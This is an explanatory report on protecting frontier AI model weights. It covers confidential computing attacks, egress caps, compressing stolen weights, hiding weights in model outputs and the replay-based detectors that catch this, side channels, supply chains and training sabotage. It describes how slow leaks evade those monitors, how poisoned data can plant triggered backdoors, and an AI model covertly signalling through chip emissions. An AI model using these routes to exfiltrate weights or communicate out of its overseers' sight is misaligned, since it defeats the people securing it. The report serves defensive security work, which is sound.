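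Physical access isn't always necessary either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's Milan chips that used a firmware flaw to run code on the built-in security processor and then read a secret seed from its fuses. AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from this seed, so anyone who has it can sign a report that the machine is fully updated, whatever it is really running. An update cannot replace the seed because it is fixed in the hardware. Buyers can avoid Milan, which dates from 2021, but newer chips could have similar flaws.

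Most of these attacks targeted keys and memory in general, but attackers could realistically use them to steal a model. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory.

### The makers' reply

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that Intel does not plan one either. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

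Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the customer fears a hacker who has taken over the provider's software. *TEE Anchor* argues that attackers have to install an interposer on the machine, so a well-guarded data center resists them better. But customers also buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the provider, and the provider owns the building, employs the guards and repairs the servers. The data center's physical security does not help against a dishonest provider, or a government that can compel one. The makers' claim of protection "even from the cloud provider" therefore holds only against the provider's administrators working through software.

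Guarding the building works well against outsiders and, with two-person rules, against a single corrupt technician. An operator that relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs) therefore still needs strong physical protection.

### Features the SL5 draft asks of future chips

The SL5 Task Force cannot accept the makers' exclusion of physical attacks, because top-priority operations by major states could well include opening a server. Thiergart and colleagues also object that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's TEE both to isolate the GPU's memory and to verify its code, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD CPU can expose weights on the GPU. They want future accelerators to protect themselves even if an attacker fully controls the host computer.

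| Feature | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Identity and keys | The manufacturer builds in a unique identity, and the host cannot reach the chip's key storage |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator itself decides what the host may read and shuts it out before decrypting anything |
| Encrypted connections | The hardware encrypts all data between accelerators |
| Verified code | The accelerator rejects unsigned firmware and unsigned programs, even from a host administrator |
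| Tamper protection | The chip detects physical attacks wherever it handles unencrypted data, and may respond by erasing that data |

Blackwell already has part of this list, since it encrypts NVLink traffic and produces signed reports. Memory isolation seems the most important missing item because with it, security would no longer depend on the processor working correctly. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this for another type of AI chip. Its firmware also checks that tasks run in an approved order.

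Tamper protection is probably the hardest to add. It has to cover the computing cores and their memory, where the weights are unencrypted, and not only a small security chip. The draft also calls for manufacturers to guard against tampering while they design and make the chips, since someone who plants a backdoor at the factory could bypass all the other protections.

Buyers cannot add these features later, so the draft tells organizations to require them in purchase contracts and to negotiate while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer should test a sample by trying to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned code. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time for their 2028–2029 goal.

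Nvidia now advertises a third generation of confidential computing with its Rubin chips. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* also offers "Confidential Bare Metal" to developers of frontier models. Buyers should ask whether these products still depend on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) and whether Nvidia still excludes physical attacks.

Experts want both better use of current TEEs and new hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

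### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues propose a software measure, CloakLM, that works on existing GPUs. Serving programs normally place a model's layers in order, in large continuous blocks of memory. A thief who copies the raw memory can use that order to reassemble the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across the GPU's physical memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It also fills the PCIe link with harmless traffic to slow down copying. The serving program keeps a map of where the weights are, so the model's answers do not change.

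In tests on L40S GPUs with three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, the method caused no measurable slowdown while the models were answering requests, provided that the memory was reshuffled only about once every 1,500 steps. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The extra traffic lengthened start-up by 9 seconds for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest.

Without CloakLM, the researchers reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time, because 64 megabytes make up 32 pieces, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10^35) ways.

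A smarter thief would look for clues to the order instead of trying every one. The weights inside each piece remain unencrypted and in sequence, so their statistics may reveal which layer they came from. If the developer had fine-tuned a public model, a thief could probably match many pieces against the public version. The experiments did not test such attacks. The PCIe eavesdropping test was only an emulation, and it used a small image classifier. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, but this delay helps only if somebody notices the copying before it finishes.

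CloakLM also assumes a different attacker. It defends against a neighboring machine, another GPU on the same network or a device attached to the hardware. Jain and colleagues trust the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, so a provider's administrator who controls the host can read the map and put the pieces back in order.

| Attacker | Confidential computing | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
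| Administrator of the host or hypervisor | Blocks access unless the TEE has a flaw | No protection |
| Someone with a device on the PCIe link | Gets encrypted data | Gets unencrypted data in scrambled order |
| Someone who reads the GPU's memory chips | Gets unencrypted weights in normal order | Gets unencrypted weights in scrambled order |
| Someone with an interposer on the server's main memory | Published attacks succeed on several processors | Not designed for this attack |

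The CloakLM paper describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is fair. Since CloakLM adds little overhead, a developer could reasonably add it to confidential computing to make weights copied directly from GPU memory harder to use. It should not replace a trusted execution environment when the developer distrusts the provider.

### When attestation should change a buyer's confidence

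A valid attestation report should reassure a buyer only to the extent that the attacker they fear is less likely than an honest machine to produce one. Suppose a buyer first puts the chance that an attacker controls the machine at 10%, and an honest machine passes the check 99% of the time. If the attacker would pass only 1% of the time, a valid report lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the attacker has extracted an attestation key and passes as often as an honest machine, the chance stays at 10%.

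An attestation report should make a buyer more confident that the weights are protected from a remote intruder, another tenant or an administrator without physical access. For this, the report must cover software that the buyer has reviewed, running on a chip with no known way to steal its keys. The key to the weights must also be released only after a check that the provider does not control. A screenshot showing that confidential mode is on does not establish any of these conditions.

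Attestation should add little to a buyer's confidence if the buyer fears the provider itself or a state that can reach the servers, if the processor is an EPYC Milan, or if the verifier accepts reports from any chip of the right model. When an AI model is spread over several GPUs, a valid report is good evidence about each GPU and the confidential VM, but no evidence about how the provider has configured the switches between the GPUs.

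## Limiting how fast weights can leave the data center

An intruder who can read the decrypted weights still has to get them out of the data center, and their size makes the transfer difficult and hard to hide. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize a terabyte or dictate it over the phone.

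An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the data center, so copying out files as large as a model's weights takes longer. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes enforcing the limit in hardware. An intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting, but not the capacity of a physical link. The cap slows every transfer equally, so it still works when monitoring has missed the intruder. Because it only delays theft, the delay has to outlast either the time the operator needs to find the intruder or the time the model stays valuable.

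*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) was an early proposal for AI companies to limit uploads from data centers so that model weights are harder to steal. A later review of the post argued that such limits could slow network theft so much that a thief would need a physical attack instead.

### How long a theft takes

The calculation needs only one formula:

time to steal = size in bits ÷ permitted bits per second

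A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (one million bits) per second, copying it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table also shows times for two smaller versions of the model, which a thief might produce by compressing the weights before copying them.

| Cap | 8 bits per weight (no compression) | 1.15 bits per weight | 0.1 bits per weight |
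|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 32 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days | 28 hours |

The compressed sizes come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers also compress models, but they need the result to run quickly. A thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage later with some extra training. In the main experiment, the researchers cut a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to about 1.15, then trained it on one billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

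Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, measured from 16 bits per weight. A model already stored at 8 bits shrinks only about sevenfold. The result was also much worse for a model with 7 billion weights, whose score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it got far less repair training. The evidence for the 0.1-bit figure is weaker still, because it shows only how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the compressed model still worked. An operator should probably use the middle column for planning and leave a margin, since larger models seemed easier to compress.

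The same researchers tried to make theft harder or less useful. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also tried changing the weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. This failed against an attacker who knew how to convert the pieces to a standard form, although rebuilding a whole model this way seemed difficult. The most practical measure was a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made, which can help investigators trace a leak but doesn't slow it. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

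### Why the cap suits internal use

The cap cannot be lower than the traffic the site needs to send. A token of text takes up about 4 bytes, so a public service that sends a million tokens per second needs 32 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief could take a terabyte of weights in about 3 days, or 10 hours after compressing them to 1.15 bits per weight. An internal research service that sends 10,000 tokens per second needs a hundredth of the capacity, so the same theft would take about 290 days uncompressed or 42 days compressed.

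A thief who used the public service's whole allowance would crowd out customers, who would complain. But theft that made up 1% of the traffic might go unnoticed, and it would move as much data as the internal service's entire allowance. The cap is therefore a strong defense for a model that few people use, but it is weak when the model serves millions.

A thief can smuggle weights out faster if the model's output includes images and sound. Brown and colleagues modeled a thief who hides weights in a tenth of the output sent to 200,000 accounts. By their formula, stealing 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, compressed 32-fold, would take about 188 days if users receive only text, less than 4 days if each user also receives one image per day, and about four and a half hours if 30 minutes of speech is added. These assumptions are rough and pessimistic, but the results still support the researchers'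 advice to generate media on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text.

Operators can also compress the legitimate traffic and lower the cap accordingly. Language models are good at this because they can predict text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier such methods shrank Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size, and that having a model rewrite its answers more concisely before compression reduced them to about 3%. At 3%, the public service would need only about 1 megabit per second, and stealing the uncompressed terabyte of weights would take 96 days instead of 3. But the operator would have to run a smaller model outside the protected area to expand the answers, and shortened answers would annoy customers who need exact code or complete documents.

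Rinberg and colleagues let a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits crossed the boundary. Of the problems that only the large model had originally solved, the small model then solved 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. But when the small model answered its own questions, it did as well or better on three of the eight tests and was close behind on several others. Much of the gain evidently came from giving it more time to reason. The method is interesting for research but does not replace sending full answers.

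At least one frontier developer has started using egress limits. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security measures, and calls them more experimental than the rest. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal weights before being detected, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting limits helped immediately by forcing the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

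Anthropic did not publish its egress limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Its list of required controls for outside partners does not mention egress limits either, although the list may be incomplete. A developer that rents computing power should settle the limits in its contract, because the cloud provider usually controls the network equipment that would enforce them.

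### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft designs its network around the egress limit. The network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, weight enclaves hold every system that handles the weights directly. Researchers work mostly in the part of the network outside the enclaves and receive results across the enclave boundary, where the egress limit applies.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep that traffic small. Operators can move systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave. Software there can also combine results before sending them and remove the model's intermediate reasoning, which is often much longer than the final answer. For some research, the protected model could send out only a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave could carry it out.

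According to the draft, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A company whose researchers regularly need huge outputs, such as synthetic training datasets, would need other controls or a much bigger enclave.

Training across several sites is a more serious problem. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. But in ordinary distributed training, the sites frequently exchange gradients, which contain one correction for each weight and can be about as large as the model. The cap slows gradients as much as stolen weights. At 1 megabit per second, two sites training the terabyte model could exchange a full set of gradients about once every three months.

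Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may be infeasible under their rules. Their one alternative, which is speculative, is for sites doing reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) to exchange gradients on physical drives once a day. They also ask for evidence on whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link from a major state. If they could, the rule might change. For now, a developer that wants SL5 protection would have to fit its training run into one facility, with enough land and electricity for the whole run.

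### RAND's inference data centers

RAND's SL5 design, published in August 2026, avoids the training problem because its sites only run finished models. Each site is divided into strictly separated zones, some of which are connected by data diodes. A diode is hardware that can physically send data in only one direction, so an attacker who gets a malicious request in cannot use the same link to get anything out. The model's answers still have to leave the site, so the outgoing path needs its own protection.

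Where zones have to communicate, the design uses formally verified protocols, meaning ones mathematically proven to follow their specification. Verification is practical only for small, simple components, so RAND calls for purpose-built parts with as few features as possible, from the overall concept down to the circuits. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, so it won't catch a leak that the specification doesn't account for.

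This design limits flexibility because the software is fixed and few people may enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A public chatbot that changes every few weeks would be a poor fit. RAND says such sites could be built today with proven technology, but its next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the practical costs are still unknown.

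### Checking answers for hidden weights

A public service has to send too much data for a cap on outgoing data alone to protect the weights. Its operator can also check the model's answers for hidden data. A language model normally has several plausible choices for the next word, and an intruder who controls the server could use those choices to encode pieces of the weights in answers that still read normally.

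The defender can catch this because the choices are not really free. Software picks each token with the help of pseudorandom numbers, which all follow from a starting number called the seed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a check that works as follows:

1. A trusted system records each prompt, its answer and the seed.
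2. A separate verification server secretly selects some of the records at random.
3. It runs the same model with the same seed and compares the tokens it gets with the tokens that the customer received.
4. Security staff investigate differences that normal variation cannot explain.

Some variation is harmless, because rounding differs slightly between runs and can change the model's choice between nearly tied tokens. In the team's experiments, this could have changed the choice for only about 2% of tokens. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating one, because the verifier already has the full text and can process all its tokens at once.

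With a 30-billion-weight model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the output could otherwise carry, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of tokens, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. For the public service generating a million tokens per second, a theft would take more than a year and a half instead of 3 days, or about 83 days instead of 10 hours if the thief compresses the weights.

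These figures hold only if the attacker cannot tamper with the records or the verification server, and someone who has already taken over the main servers may well be able to. Separate hardware would help. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the research nonprofit MIRI, describes prototype network taps that could copy the traffic for another cluster to check. Enforcing an egress limit requires only measuring the amount of data, but a tap usually records its content, so the copies would need protection too.

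Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. A patient thief could exploit this by leaking so little per answer that no single answer looks unusual. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, addressed the problem with a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × [1 + λ(A − q)]

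*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 otherwise. The operator measures *q*, the rate at which harmless answers look suspicious, beforehand on trusted traffic. The stake, *λ*, determines how strongly each answer moves the score. If *q* is 0.2 and *λ* is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.6 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.6. With harmless traffic, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the score does not tend to rise. If a leak makes half the answers suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 24 answers.

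The researchers averaged seven such scores, each for a different degree of suspicion, and set the alarm at 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee holds only while the software and the mix of prompts stay similar to those in the trusted sample, so an operator has to measure *q* again after a significant change.

The method caught every simulated leak by an attacker who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can choose to hide data only where harmless differences are common. This leaks data more slowly but is much harder to detect. The table shows the share of these leaks that the method caught within 250 answers, with the hidden bits per token in parentheses.

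| Model | Slowest leak | Medium leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two, both mixture-of-experts models, had three to four times as many harmless differences as the others, which made the attacker harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause. An operator would have to test its own model on its own servers.

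Even the undetected leaks were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who controlled all the output of the million-token-per-second service would need more than eight years to steal the uncompressed terabyte, or a little over a year if the weights were compressed to 1.15 bits each. That seems tolerable for a model that will be outdated by then. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup would need only that key.

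### Routes around the cap

A cap on the connection to customers doesn't limit data leaving by other routes. IAPS points to the management networks that administrators use to control servers, which may have their own outside connection. Backup systems and monitoring services can have one too. The operator has to find all of these connections and apply the limit to their combined transfer rate.

The total also has to include data leaving every copy of the model. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Even 100 sites, each capped at only 1 megabit per second, could together leak a terabyte in 22 hours.

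Carrying data out on a drive is faster than sending it over most networks. Someone who walks out with a one-terabyte drive in ten minutes has moved data at about 13 gigabits per second. The SL5 draft makes this risk harder to avoid because its enclaves rely on drives for large transfers. Encryption and the approvals for moving weights therefore have to protect any data that is moved on drives because of the cap on network transfers.

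An attacker might also use a covert channel, such as a signal hidden in a server's power use, but the size of the weights would again make the theft slow. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that stealing a model with 70 billion one-byte weights at 5 kilobits per second would take over three years. Stealing the trillion-weight model at that speed would take about 50 years, or about 7 if the weights were compressed to 1.15 bits each. An operator can therefore tolerate a very slow leak of weights, but not of keys, which are much smaller.

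Neither the cap nor the replay check would recognize distillation, in which a customer trains another model on the answers.

### Stealing algorithms instead of weights

An egress limit offers almost no protection for the methods used to build a model. An employee could remember a new training technique, and a short description of it might take up 5 kilobytes, which would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second cap in 0.04 seconds.

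Stolen weights are a finished model that the thief can use immediately, but the model becomes dated and doesn't improve by itself. Stealing the methods used to build it could improve every model the thief trains from then on, provided they have the chips and data. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so protecting the methods requires protecting the weights first.

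Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such insights. The experts they consulted thought that exploiting people and careless procedures was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people and few computers hold all of it. This is harder on researchers than a cap on network traffic, because they can't discuss some of their work with colleagues.

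Protecting the weights can also conflict with protecting research ideas. When a protected model sends an experiment plan out of its enclave to save bandwidth, the weights stay inside, but the plan may contain ideas a rival wants. The surrounding network then needs strong protection too, even though it holds none of the protected weights.

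## Securing the building, the hardware and the training run

An egress limit does not stop an attacker who tampers with a server before delivery, or one who wants to ruin a model rather than copy it. Defenses against these attackers depend on the site, the building and the suppliers, which an operator chooses long before the first training run.

### Decisions that come before construction

IAPS concludes that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start than to add later, and that some features must be built in. For example, shielding a room against electromagnetic leakage requires an unbroken conductive layer around its walls, floor and ceiling, with a filter or seal wherever a pipe or cable passes through. Installing this in a finished data center would mean working around racks, cooling pipes and power lines. Emptying a site with 20,000 chips for 30 days would also lose 14.4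 million chip-hours.

| Decision | When to make it | Why it is hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Location, and distance to neighbors and guards | Before buying land | The building cannot move |
| Shielded, continuous enclosure | Before the walls go up | Equipment blocks the surfaces |
| Protected cable routes | Before the floors and ducts are finished | New routes cut through the enclosure |
| Room for shielded racks | During structural and cooling design | They may need more space and different cooling |
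| Spare transformers and generators | With the original order | Replacements can take years to arrive |

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, warns that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that nobody can upgrade to the necessary security (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). The warning applies mainly to sites meant to resist a major state. An operator unsure whether it will need SL5 could pay now for the things it cannot change later, such as the location and the cable routes, and postpone the shielded racks. Even this may be hard to justify to shareholders because, as IAPS points out, a company does not bear all the harm a breach does to society.

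### Rooms built for classified intelligence

US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in rooms that follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts this standard to AI. Under the draft, every machine with a network path to the protected weights must be in a "Red Zone". Areas without such a path are "Black Zones" and may be in the same building.

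| Requirement for a Red Zone | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless safety codes require them | Hidden entry and observation |
| Sound insulation | Eavesdropping on conversations |
| Two interlocking doors at each entrance, with sensors that detect a second person | Following an employee inside |
| Alarms at entry points and motion sensors inside | Entry while nobody is there |
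| Radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
| Hardened, alarmed conduit for weight-enclave traffic that leaves the zone | Tapping cables |

The draft requires the conduit even for encrypted traffic, so a spy would have to get past both the alarms and the encryption. For links between facilities, it also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, because a single flaw is unlikely to affect both.

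Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside locked containers, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. A running server can't sit in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems to apply. A remote site with cheap electricity would probably need its own guards around the clock.

Repairs also take up custodians' time, because custodians have to escort outside technicians. If a large site had 20 one-hour repairs a day and two custodians attended each, escorting would take 40 working hours a day. The company would have to design racks that need less attention or train more custodians, though it wants as few custodians as possible.

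The draft's weakest point is that it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the finished room. Either would be under pressure to accept a building the company has already paid for, so approval from an outside inspector would be more convincing. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers. A data center needs far more power and cooling than an office for analysts, and every pipe or cable needs another opening in the enclosure.

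### Electromagnetic leakage

A chip gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it processes. An attacker who knows the input can guess a weight, predict the signal it would produce and compare the prediction with a measurement. Repeating this many times shows which guess fits best.

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights from an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. The attackers placed a probe next to the GPU and recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days. They already knew the model's structure and could choose its inputs.

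In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of attack to Tensor Cores, the GPU circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large language models. They extracted weights at close range from a tiny two-layer image network running on a similar small computer. In a separate, exploratory test, they detected leakage through glass, 100 centimeters from a consumer graphics card running a language model.

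Copying a frontier model this way still seems far-fetched, since it has perhaps a trillion weights spread over many chips that all emit signals at once. An encryption key is a more realistic target because it is tiny by comparison. So is a fine-tuned version of a public model. Horvath and colleagues explain that a common method of fine-tuning changes only a small set of weights, and the attacker needs only those.

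IAPS considers current AI chips poorly defended against such attacks and hard for independent researchers to study, because their designs are secret. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, data center standards rarely require enough protection against leakage.

The SL5 draft requires shielded racks inside the shielded room for systems that process the protected models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its chip's emissions to send messages. Shielding won't stop a recorder hidden inside the rack, so the operator still has to inspect what goes into it. An operator aiming for SL3 would do better to spend the shielding money on access control.

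### From the factory to the rack

A server passes through many companies before anyone switches it on, and each has an opportunity to alter it.

| Stage | What someone could alter | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Circuits and built-in keys | Screening of designers, tests of sample chips | A hidden circuit that stays inactive during tests |
| Board and server assembly | Components and firmware | Supplier records, X-ray comparison with a trusted board | False records, or changes inside a chip |
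| Shipping and storage | Any part, or the whole server | Seals, serial numbers, delivery records | Skilled opening and resealing |
| Installation | Cables, cooling and power equipment, management settings | Escorted installers, measured firmware | Parts that cannot report their firmware |
| Repairs and updates | Replacement parts and new firmware | Locked spare-part store, repeated inspection, signed updates | A bad part or update from an approved supplier |

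Supplier records should list each important component, its maker and everyone who handled it. The SL5 draft also calls for lists of approved manufacturers and more than one supplier where possible. But few companies make AI hardware, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that this weakens the buyer's bargaining position.

Comparing the firmware's fingerprint at startup with that of a known good version catches changes made during shipping or by a previous tenant, but not a backdoor already in the manufacturer's official version, because the fingerprints will match.

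Physical inspection is slow, so buyers usually inspect a sample. Suppose a buyer receives 2,500 servers and takes 50 of them apart. If someone has altered 25 servers, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 40%. If someone has altered only one, the chance is 2%, and the inspector still has to notice the change. Inspection therefore works better against large-scale counterfeiting than against a spy who needs to alter only one server. Buyers can make the spy's job harder by choosing the servers for the weight enclave at random after delivery.

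Spare parts should get the same checks as new servers, even though a replacement often arrives when an expensive cluster is idle and everyone wants the part installed immediately. Parts that leave the site need controls too, since a discarded drive may contain a model checkpoint.

### Dependence on components made in China

With help from 21 experts, IAPS identified neglected attacks on AI data centers, including tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before they are installed. It considers components made in China especially risky but warns that those made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. It recommends that governments find out which components come from China and move production to more trusted places.

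China could also stop or delay deliveries. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI study based on more than 100 interviews, predicts that replacing these supply chains will take years. According to Perrigo, many critical parts are already on back order for several years, and the study predicts that waits for Chinese transformers and generators will lengthen "mysteriously" as the AI race intensifies.

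Some US agencies have begun to ban certain foreign-made data center equipment, as *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes. Replacing everything at once would delay construction and might force buyers to accept untested suppliers. Carnegie Mellon University has published a proposal to move production to the US only where the risk requires it. An operator can apply the same idea by starting with parts that contain software and have a network connection, since a cooling controller that accepts remote updates is more useful for spying than a steel pipe. For simple but scarce parts, keeping spares may be enough.

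### Ways to sabotage training

The national security professionals interviewed by Harris and Harris described a scenario in which China steals what it needs from a leading US developer, then deniably sabotages the developer's further work. Such a saboteur would want the damage to look accidental.

One way to attack a training run is to plant examples in its data that teach the model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, then do something harmful. The SL5 draft requires all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The operator should therefore record where each batch of data came from and when training used it, so that it can later trace what a bad source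 affected.

An attacker can also change the training software so that it makes small errors, alter a checkpoint and wait for the next restart to load it, or change how one chip behaves. The effects might resemble silent data corruption from a defective chip.

### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

Three kinds of test help to narrow down the cause. They work only if the operator sets them up before anything goes wrong.

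The first measure is to sign checkpoints. When the training system saves one, it computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a key that storage administrators cannot reach. The signed record should also contain the software version, the position in the training data and the fingerprint of the previous checkpoint. If the signature check fails, the file has changed since the system saved it. Scattered random errors suggest a bad disk, while a complete and well-formed set of different weights suggests that someone replaced the file deliberately. A valid signature does not prove that the weights are sound, because a compromised training system will sign damaged weights too.

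The second is to repeat calculations. The operator reruns a training step from a saved checkpoint, using the same data on different chips. Results can differ harmlessly because of rounding, so the operator needs either software that gives identical results every time or a measured tolerance for these differences. Repeating one step in 200 would take about 0.5% of the computing, equivalent to 100 of the 20,000 chips.

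The third is a restart test, in which the operator loads an older checkpoint onto different machines with freshly installed software and trains for a while. If the problem disappears, it probably came from the original machines, their software or something that happened after that checkpoint.

| Result | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint's signature fails | Storage system and its access logs |
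| One chip gives a different answer | Move the chip to another server and see whether the fault follows it |
| All chips repeat the same bad result | Data, software or an earlier checkpoint |
| A clean restart removes the problem | Software and machines changed since the older checkpoint |

Restart tests can also show when the damage began. Saving a checkpoint every six hours produces 120 in a month. The operator can find the first bad one in about seven tests by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, provided the damage stays visible once it appears.

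None of these tests proves intent. A fault that follows one chip could still be tampering, and a bad result that every chip repeats could be an honest programming mistake. Faults are more suspicious if they cluster around one person's changes, one supplier's parts or the most important stages of training. A hidden trigger from poisoned data is even harder to detect, because rerunning the training on the same data will reproduce it.

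### What a restart costs

If a run on 20,000 chips fails and restarts from a six-hour-old checkpoint, it loses 20,000 × 6 = 120,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that is $360,000, not counting the time needed to restart.

Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save may interrupt training. Suppose that a save takes two minutes and the run fails once a day at a random time, which is plausible given the daily hardware failures that Guo and Tomlinson describe. An average failure then loses half an interval. With *T* hours between saves, the daily cost in chip-hours is:

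16,000 ÷ *T* + 10,000 × *T*

The first term is the time spent saving and the second is the work lost in the failure.

| Time between saves | Saving | Lost work | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2,667 | 60,000 | 62,667 |
| 76 minutes | 12,600 | 12,700 | 25,300 |
| 15 minutes | 64,000 | 2,500 | 66,500 |

Saving the training run about every 76 minutes wastes the least computing time. It also helps against an attacker who repeatedly crashes the run just before it saves. If the run saved every six hours, four crashes a day would stop all progress. With 76-minute intervals, the attacker would need about 19 crashes a day, which would be hard to pass off as bad luck.

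Saving checkpoints frequently does little against sabotage that goes unnoticed. If nobody notices the damage for ten days, the operator loses 4.8 million chip-hours however often it saves, and it loses the entire run if it has deleted every checkpoint from before the damage. It should therefore keep some old checkpoints for months and protect them as carefully as the newest one, since each is another copy of the weights.

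### Power and cooling

Attackers who cannot reach the computers may be able to reach the equipment that keeps them running. The Gladstone study claims, as Perrigo reports, that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The study also relays an account of an attempted attack on a single component that would have put a site out of action for months if it had succeeded. The public version leaves out the details, so outsiders can't check either claim. The long repair times are easier to believe, because operators wait a long time for critical parts. A site with 20,000 chips would lose 86.4 million chip-hours in 180 days without power, or 720 times the loss from the six-hour restart.

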